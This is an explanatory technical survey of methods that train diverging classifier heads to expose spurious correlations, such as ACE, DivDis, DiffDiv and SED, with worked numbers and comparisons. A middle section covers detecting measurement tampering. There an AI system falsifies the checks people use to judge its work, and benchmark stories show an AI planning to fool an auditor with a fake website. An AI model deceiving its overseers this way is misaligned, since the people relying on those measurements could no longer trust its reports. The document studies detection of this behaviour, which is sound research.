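The same freedom is a drawback on balanced data. Suppose one head classifies by background and the other predicts "waterbird" only for waterbirds over water. They differ on landbirds over water and agree on everything else. With a combined bound of 0.1 and plenty of landbirds over water, this pair has a loss of zero, even though the second head mislabels every waterbird on land. Separate bounds would penalize the pair.

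#### When the source data include some exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on the ordinary Waterbirds data, where a few of the labeled pictures have a mismatched background. The pool's mix rate was 0.5. These are the accuracies, in percent, when both heads trained on bird labels.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
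| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

The gap between DivDis and the 0.5 version of ACE is within the variation between runs on birds but almost 18 points on the background, so ACE separated the two concepts far more cleanly. The 0.1 version's worst-group accuracy was hardly better than that of ordinary training, even though its bound was true and its loss was proper.

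### Estimating the bound without labels

A safe bound can be nearly useless, and choosing a more useful one risks error, so Daniels and colleagues tried to estimate the mix rate from the pool itself. They propose training ACE repeatedly with different bounds and tracking the loss on held-out data.

ACE averages its loss over the selected examples, so selecting more of them doesn't by itself raise the loss. As long as the bound is at or below the true rate, with good heads the selection can consist entirely of real separating examples. If the bound is higher, the selection also includes aligned examples, and each of them has a high loss.

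If a pool has a true mix rate of 0.25, split evenly between the two directions, and each head gives the correct answer for its own concept with 95% confidence, a separating example has a loss of 0.10 and an aligned one has a loss of 3.05.

| Bound | Aligned share of the selection | Average disagreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.57 |
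| 1 | 75% | 2.31 |

The loss stays flat as the bound rises to the true rate, then climbs steeply. Real heads would adjust, for example by becoming less certain, so the transition would be more gradual. The user picks the highest bound that doesn't make the loss substantially worse.

Daniels and colleagues tested this on the four image datasets. They varied both the total bound and the bound for the rarer pattern, then smoothed the results into a map of the loss. The map gave a very strong indication of the mix rate on the two sets of composite digit images, and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. Each point on the map requires its own training run, so the procedure takes many times as much compute as training once.

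To decide what counted as "substantially worse", Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound within the 20th percentile of the loss. They say they picked this threshold ad hoc, using oracle information about the true mix rate and the test accuracy. The results therefore show that a workable threshold exists for the four datasets tested, but not that 20% would work on another dataset.

The paper also describes the threshold in two ways that aren't equivalent, as a percentile of the runs and, in the discussion of limitations, as 20% of the range of the loss. In a hypothetical set of ten runs, the bounds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the pool's true rate is 0.5. The first five runs have losses between 0.19 and 0.23, with the two lowest at bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, and the losses of the other five rise from 0.6 to 1.8. The best 20% of runs are the two lowest, so the percentile rule would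 choose 0.3. A fifth of the range is 0.32, so the range rule would admit any run with a loss up to 0.51 and choose 0.5. Smoothing might bring the two answers closer, but a user would still have to decide which rule to follow.

Another drawback of using a relative threshold to detect ambiguity is that it returns a bound even if the pool contains no separating examples, because some run always has the lowest loss. To notice that case, the user would have to look at the absolute loss and know how low it should be.

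#### When the loss gives a false reading

The estimate measures how much confident disagreement the heads can sustain. This equals the mix rate only if the heads have no easier way to disagree. In the earlier pool of photographs and sketches, one tenth of the pictures were separating, but heads that gave opposite answers on every sketch could keep the loss low up to a bound of 0.5. The procedure would then report five times the true rate, and the flat loss would seem to support that wrong estimate.

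In the experiments without such a shift, ACE's total loss on held-out source and pool examples correlated almost perfectly with test performance, a stronger correlation than for DivDis or D-BAT. Runs with a lower loss on held-out source labels alone tended to do worse on the test. Two heads that both copy the easy feature fit the source labels very well, so a user who tuned ACE by source accuracy could choose runs that had missed the ambiguity.

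### A test on faked measurements

Daniels and colleagues also used ACE to detect measurement tampering, in which an AI system falsifies the measurements that people use to judge its work. They used two of the four text datasets from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which imitate this problem.

Diamond in a Vault consists of short Python programs. In each one, a vault starts with a diamond inside, and a "protector" and a "robber" each carry out some actions. Three checks then test for the diamond by its shine, its hardness and the text the vault prints. In a fake success, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. For example, the robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fixes the shine and the printed text at the values a diamond would give.

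Generated Stories contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting a bank's website, calling the bank and analyzing the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor, for instance with a fake website.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the real outcome, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The trusted part serves as the source data and the untrusted part as the pool.

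#### How common the fakes were

Daniels and colleagues give a fake-positive rate of about 10%. That is a share of the whole pool, and it is easy to mistake for a share of the apparent successes, which is considerably higher. Of the 20,000 untrusted diamond programs in the benchmark,

- 40% are real successes
- 10% are fake successes
- 35% have three negative measurements
- 15% have measurements that contradict one another.

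One in five apparent successes is therefore fake. In Generated Stories, about 45% of apparent successes are fake, and these fakes make up roughly 15% of the untrusted stories.

ACE's bound applies to the whole pool, so the setting of 0.1 was exactly right for the diamonds and somewhat low for the stories. The experiment shows what ACE can do with a well-chosen bound, but gives little evidence about how it would cope with an unknown mix.

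ACE also relied on some prior knowledge, since Daniels and colleagues sought only disagreements in which the measurements are positive and the outcome is bad. (In some of the stories an outsider tries to hide a success, but Roger and colleagues built the datasets so that a good outcome almost always comes with positive measurements.) Restricting the disagreements this way also makes it possible to choose a head without extra labels, because the head that answers "bad" where the two differ is the one meant to track the real outcome.

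ACE has to rank a whole batch before it can select anything, but with language models the batch may be too large to process at once. If ACE ranked pieces of four examples separately with a bound of 0.1, rounding down would select none. Daniels and colleagues therefore ran the whole batch through the model first to rank the examples, then processed it again in pieces to compute the updates.

#### ACE against the best existing detector

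The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one, averaged over eight seeds. The comparison included DivDis and two simple baselines, one trained only on trusted examples to recognize success and one that predicts whether all the measurements will be positive.

It also included the strongest method from the benchmark paper, probing for evidence of tampering. This method uses untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, on the assumption that they involve something like a failed attempt at tampering. It trains a small classifier on a language model's internal features to tell these examples from trusted ones, then applies the classifier to cases where every measurement is positive.

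The probe scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE was within one percentage point of the probe on the diamonds and well ahead of the baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored below ACE, by a larger margin on the stories.

A one-point gap is smaller than the difference between two labs running the same method. Daniels and colleagues report probe scores of 0.985 and 0.961, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in an earlier paper. They suspect that small differences in the starting model explain the discrepancy, and they warn against comparing figures across the two papers.

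ACE and DivDis reached their scores without using the measurements on untrusted examples. That could matter in practice, because a system skilled enough that it always succeeded at tampering would leave no contradictory measurements for the probe to learn from. There may also be only one measurement. A commenter in the discussion of *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubted that anyone could construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want AI systems to do.

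However, the two datasets that would have tested this advantage were left out. Roger and colleagues note that these two, their Text Properties and Function Correctness datasets, lack the strong evidence that failed tampering leaves behind. Fakes are also rarer in them, at about 3% and 5% of the untrusted training examples, so a bound of 0.1 would have been too high for both.

Daniels and colleagues did not vary the share of fakes either. Roger and colleagues varied it on the diamonds task and found that the probe remained accurate across the whole range they tried. The leading method on this task was therefore also robust to the mix, at least when it could use contradictory measurements.

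#### Harder examples throughout the pool

The untrusted examples differ from the trusted ones in more ways than tampering. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for actions in the diamond programs, and the trusted programs use only the easy ones. The trusted stories are in simple language, while the untrusted ones are more varied and often feature hacking or forgery that sounds like tampering but makes a real profit.

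A head could therefore satisfy ACE's requirement by answering "bad" on programs it has trouble classifying, whether or not the diamond is there. The untrusted diamond pool contains 8,000 real successes that a head could wrongly reject this way. Daniels and colleagues share this concern and suggest combining ACE with methods that make the features of the two parts more alike. ACE's high score on the diamonds indicates that the problem was mild there, because a head that rejected hard programs indiscriminately would have ranked many real successes below fakes. The stories had more misleading content, and the gap between ACE and the probe was also larger on them, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the misleading content caused the larger gap.

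### Who has tested ACE?

Nearly all the evidence about ACE comes from people with a stake in it. Two of the paper's six authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, founded Aligned AI, which paid for part of the work. In a 2023 Fortune article, Gorman, the company's chief executive, claimed that ACE is much better at avoiding spurious correlations. Anyone can check the proof, but the accuracy figures would be more trustworthy if another group confirmed them.

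An earlier success doesn't supply that confirmation, because most of the people who reported it also wrote the 2025 paper. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported that an ACE agent solved a standard test in which a game-playing agent is meant to get a coin but learns to run to the end of the level, where the coin always lay during training.

The 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues was still listed only as a preprint that November. A search by title found no independent replication, but it would have missed any study that mentions ACE only in its text.

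## Can the pool be chosen, filtered or generated to avoid the problem?

ACE changes the loss so that it suits more pools. A user could instead keep the loss and change the data, by collecting, generating or filtering the examples on which the heads disagree. Benoit and colleagues recommend either collecting a pool with the spurious ratio that the chosen loss requires, or estimating the pool's ratio and blending the DivDis and D-BAT losses to match.

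### Collecting a pool with a chosen mix

Suppose a pool of 1,000 pictures has 100 separating examples, and the user wants the mix rate of 0.5 that suits DivDis. They can add 800 separating pictures, or remove 800 aligned ones and train on the remaining 200. Either way, they have to tell the two kinds apart, which requires knowing the rival concept. But if they know the rival concept, they have already found the ambiguity and could resolve it by labeling a few separating examples, such as ducks in the woods.

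The advice is more useful to someone who knows the rival concept and wants an accurate classifier cheaply. For example, spotting a chest drain in an X-ray is easier than diagnosing a collapsed lung, so balancing a pool by whether each X-ray shows a drain may cost less than labeling the pool for collapsed lungs.

A user who doesn't know the rival can still collect data under varied conditions. Photographs from many habitats, seasons and times of day will probably break more correlations than photographs from one lake. But the user can't control the mix rate this way, and the extra variety can bring in new cameras and styles that make the heads disagree on irrelevant features.

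Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, who worked on ACE's forerunner at Aligned AI, recreated an old story about a tank detector that had learned to detect sunny weather. Their training pictures showed tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. On unlabeled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, the classifier put more pictures without tanks than with them at the "tank" end of its ranking. The company's software then produced a second classifier, and a person could tell what separated the two classifiers from just the two pictures on which they differed most. But the researchers had built the bias themselves, so they knew which correlation needed to be weaker in the pool.

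Taking the pool from the setting where the classifier will be used can reduce accuracy. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained DivDis ensembles on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Averaging the models' predictions gave 45.2% accuracy when the pool was a set of difficult photographs, but only 41.8% when the pool was ImageNet-R. D-BAT scored the same with either pool. Perhaps the DivDis models learned to disagree on renditions in particular, which would make their averaged predictions less accurate there.

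Part of a pool can also be more informative than the whole. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks can hide the harm from spurious correlations by averaging over dissimilar examples. Their method, OODSelect, finds coherent groups within such benchmarks. However, they study a pattern in the models' accuracy, which can't be measured on an unlabeled pool.

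### Blending the two losses

Benoit and colleagues propose the blend in a single sentence, but a simple case shows what it could achieve. Assume that both heads give definite answers and split the pool evenly between the two labels. Replace D-BAT's penalty with a fixed charge $\beta$ for each example on which the heads agree. If they differ on a share $d$ of the pool, the blended disagreement loss is

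$$\ln 2 + d\ln d + (1-d)\ln(1-d) + \beta(1-d).$$

The first three terms are the mutual information from DivDis, and the last is the simplified D-BAT charge. The total is lowest where $\beta = \ln\frac{d}{1-d}$. To put the minimum at the pool's true mix rate $r$, the user therefore has to set

$$\beta = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

This gives 0 at a mix rate of 0.5, 1.10 at 0.75 and 2.20 at 0.9. So a blend can suit mix rates between those that DivDis and D-BAT need. A blend also makes sense on the square, where the DivDis-Seq line turns too little and the D-BAT line turns too far.

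At disagreement rates below 0.5, $\beta$ would have to be negative, which means rewarding agreement. Both original losses favor more disagreement than the true concepts show at those rates, so adding them together can't cancel the error. The blend therefore can't help detect balanced concepts that rarely disagree, where improvement is most needed.

Overestimating and underestimating the mix rate also both cause problems. If the user assumes 0.75 and the true rate is 0.6, the loss rewards artificial disagreement on another 15% of the pool. If the true rate is 0.9, the loss favors heads that agree on some of the separating examples. ACE's bound is less sensitive to errors, because its loss stays proper when the user guesses too low.

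### Generating the missing combinations

Someone who can't collect separating examples might be able to generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes DiffDiv, which trains an image generator on the source pictures and uses its output as the pool.

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the researchers mix each picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

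$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t = \cos(\pi t/2).$$

The number $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). A neural network learns to recover $x$ from $z_t$. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise in 250 steps.

DiffDiv needs an imperfect generator that has learned what birds and backgrounds look like, but not that each kind of bird always appears with the same kind of background. A model that reproduced the Waterbirds-CC training pictures exactly would be useless to DiffDiv because it would never generate a duck in the woods.

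#### When to stop training the generator

Scimeca and colleagues looked for this point on ColorDSprites, a set of simple colored shapes. In their training pictures, color, orientation, scale and shape all predicted the label perfectly. They trained a separate classifier on the full dataset, where every combination occurs, and used it to count the new combinations among the generated pictures. They describe three stages:

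- **Burn-in:** many pictures count as new combinations, but they don't yet look like the dataset.
- **Originative:** new combinations are less common, but the pictures look much more like the dataset.
- **Exact:** the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly and few new combinations remain.

The generator is useful in the middle stage of its training, which comes at very different times for different datasets. For the main comparison, the researchers used generators trained for 100 epochs on the shapes, 800 on UTKFace (face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity) and 1,200 on CelebA. The UTKFace generator was trained on only 1,634 photographs, in which the three attributes always went together, but it still produced new combinations such as young girls.

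A user who doesn't know what the rival is can't train a classifier to count the new combinations. Scimeca and colleagues suggest monitoring the ensemble instead and choosing the generator that most increases the ensemble's diversity while least reducing its accuracy on the source data. But a generator can also meet that test if the heads disagree on anything that looks generated, as with the blue tint described earlier.

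#### Generated pools against real ones

For each dataset, the researchers generated 3,000 pictures and used all of them as the pool for an ensemble of 100 networks. They tried five disagreement losses, including one adapted from DivDis, and compared the results with those from a pool of real pictures in which the attributes weren't correlated. Without a disagreement loss, every network relied on the same easy cue. The table gives the percentage of networks that relied on a different cue when a disagreement loss was added.

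| Dataset and easy cue | DivDis loss, real pool | DivDis loss, generated pool | Best of five losses, real pool | Best of five losses, generated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites, color | 14 | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 6 | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| CelebA, pale skin | 0 | 0 | 14 | 9 |

The generated pools almost always scored within 5% of the real ones on the researchers' measures of diversity. On UTKFace, however, the best result with a real pool was 38 networks that relied on something other than the easy cue, compared with 23 for the best generated pool. Two pools can therefore produce similar amounts of disagreement even when the number of networks that rely on another concept differs greatly.

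Even these counts are generous, because Scimeca and colleagues counted a network as relying on a cue if its accuracy was higher on that cue than on any other, even if it hadn't learned the cue well. Many networks also stopped fitting the source labels. With generated pictures, the CelebA networks trained with the loss that turned the most of them away from skin tone averaged 65.0% source accuracy, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with the real pool, so the generator was not the main cause.

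DiffDiv also had some help in the comparison that a user wouldn't have. The researchers chose the weight on each disagreement loss using real pictures with uncorrelated attributes, the data that DiffDiv is supposed to replace.

#### Depending on what the generator recombines

The mix of attribute combinations in a generated pool is also unknown. A generator might swap colors between shapes but never put a duck in the woods, perhaps because it learns feathers and water together. The heads could then separate color from shape but would miss the ambiguity between bird and background. We can't infer from the count of new combinations on ColorDSprites how often face generators recombine each pair of attributes, or what generators would do with Waterbirds.

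Agreement on generated pictures also doesn't show how often the concepts would lead to different labels in use, since the pictures aren't a sample from that setting. However, an attacker who can add pictures only to the unlabeled pool can't influence DiffDiv. They would have to alter the source data.

### Disagreeing on the training data itself

Four of the five researchers behind DiffDiv next tried to do without a separate pool. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), encourages models to disagree on difficult training examples. Rubinstein and colleagues weight the D-BAT penalty on training example $n$ by

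$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's classification loss on that example and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss in its batch. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, their weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 6.8, so nearly all the pressure to disagree falls on the last. The average weight in a batch is $1/\bar{\ell}$, which keeps the pressure low early in training, when the models still get most examples wrong. To save time, SED compares only one random pair of models in each batch.

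On the ordinary Waterbirds data, the difficult examples probably include the few mismatched pictures, because a background classifier gets those wrong. SED can therefore find separating examples in the source data. The best of its four models scored 83.5% on the worst group, compared with 87.2% for DivDis, 78.3% for D-BAT and 76.5% for ordinary training. With all four models' predictions combined, SED did best, scoring 80.6% against 78.3% for both DivDis and D-BAT. This is a good result for SED, because DivDis and D-BAT had a separate pool with many more mismatched pictures.

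Under complete spurious correlation, SED has no examples to find where the two concepts imply different labels, and only those examples could separate the concepts. The difficult pictures in Waterbirds-CC might be blurred or show unusual birds, but both concepts imply the same label for every one of them. If two models disagree on one of these pictures, at least one model therefore contradicts both concepts.

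In their ImageNet experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues tuned one SED ensemble of five models to detect corrupted images. On ordinary validation images, the five models gave almost five different answers per image, and the ensemble was right 1.0% of the time. It still detected corruption better than the other ensembles because its models disagreed slightly more on corrupted images. But if it were used to detect ambiguous concepts, it would flag practically every image.

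A search for direct successors to SED found none, so the problem of complete correlation appears to remain open for this approach.

### Filtering out unfamiliar examples

A novelty detector scores each example by how unlike the training data it is. It might help to sort a pool that contains separating examples along with sketches, fog and parrots, but Daniels and colleagues warn that it may flag aligned examples from a new domain.

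It may also miss separating examples such as a photograph of a duck in the woods, where the duck and the woods are both familiar and only the combination is new.

In the earlier pool of 500 photographs and 500 sketches, a tenth of each had mismatched backgrounds. A detector might flag 90% of the sketches, half the mismatched photographs and 10% of the matched photographs.

| Pool | Pictures | Separating examples | Mix rate | Share of sketches |
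|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| Without the flagged pictures | 480 | 30 | 6% | 10% |
| Only the flagged pictures | 520 | 70 | 13% | 87% |

Discarding the flagged pictures removes most of the sketches, which should reduce false alarms about style, but it also removes 70 of the 100 separating examples, so ACE's lower bound of 10% no longer holds. Keeping only the flagged pictures raises the mix rate slightly, but leaves a pool that is mostly sketches.

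Real detectors may be even less suited to this job. Rubinstein and colleagues measured the probability that their best ensemble would rank a random shifted image as more novel than a random ordinary one. It was 0.98 and 0.94 for two collections of images from new classes, 0.89 for severe corruption and 0.68 for mild corruption. So the ensemble was best at finding pictures like the parrots, for which neither label is right, and also good at finding badly degraded pictures, on which the concepts may still agree. None of the four tests was designed to test new combinations of familiar features.

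A further problem is that filtering by the novelty score, called the Predictive Diversity Score, would use one set of heads' disagreements to choose the examples on which the next set should disagree. The score takes the highest probability that any model gives to each possible label, then averages these values over the labels. With two labels and two certain models, it is 0.5 when the models agree and 1 when they disagree. If the first heads both sort by background, they will agree about an image of a duck in the woods, and it will get a low score.

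A person can check a filter by looking at what it discards. In the example above, a random sample of 20 of the 520 flagged pictures has about a 95% chance of including a mismatched bird. This takes much less work than reviewing the whole pool, but it works less well for rare ambiguities and for rivals that people don't notice at a glance.

### Letting an agent gather the pool

A game-playing agent can collect its own unlabeled experience. Aligned AI's 2023 CoinRun agent, which had to distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level, did this by exploring levels with the coin in other places. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it received no information about rewards in those levels.

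Fortune reported that the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different locations. Armstrong said he saw good progress with half as many, and the company hoped eventually to need none. That is a small pool, but exploration can find separating examples only if the environment contains some, and the experimenters had provided them by moving the coin.

What the agent has learned to do also affects the mix. An agent that has learned to run right will often reach the end of a level without the coin, but may rarely pick up a coin along the way. Its experience could therefore contain many separating examples of one kind and few of the other, like the CelebA-CC pools with almost no blond men.

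According to Fortune, the agent forms two hypotheses about its objective and tests which one better explains the new data. It isn't clear what such a test could show, because levels without rewards can show that the goals differ but not which one the designers meant. In one version of the agent, a person picked the intended goal by choosing between two images, each showing success under one of the goals. Another version cautiously pursued both goals.

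The method is also only partly documented in public. A reader of the tank example who asked how the technology worked was told that details would appear in a forthcoming paper. The 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues, which describes ACE as a patent-pending class of algorithms, gives the full loss for image and text classifiers with two labels. An agent that chooses actions and learns from rewards would need more than that loss, so the classifier results can't count as replicating the CoinRun result.

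### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a chosen mix | The user knows the rival | Finding or sorting examples | A mix that doesn't suit the loss |
| Vary the collection conditions | Some of the changes break the correlation | More collection, and new shifts in the pool | Missing separating examples |
| Blend the losses | The user knows the mix rate, and it is at least 0.5 for balanced concepts | Estimating the rate | A mix between the two methods' ideal rates |
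| Generate a pool with DiffDiv | The generator recombines the right features | Training a generator and choosing when to stop | No suitable pool |
| Use hard training examples with SED | The source data include exceptions | Some accuracy on ordinary data | No separate pool |
| Filter by novelty | The detector reacts to irrelevant shifts but not to new combinations | Lost separating examples | False alarms from other shifts |
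| Explore | The correlation breaks somewhere the agent can safely go | Time in the new environment | Missing separating examples |

For someone who doesn't know the rival concept, varied collection is the best starting point, because it can supply real separating examples and doesn't depend on a generator or a novelty detector. A generated pool could then be a second test. If heads trained with the real pool agree, but heads trained with the generated one disagree about ducks in the woods, the user can look for that combination in new photographs. If they find some, labeling a few will show which concept was meant.
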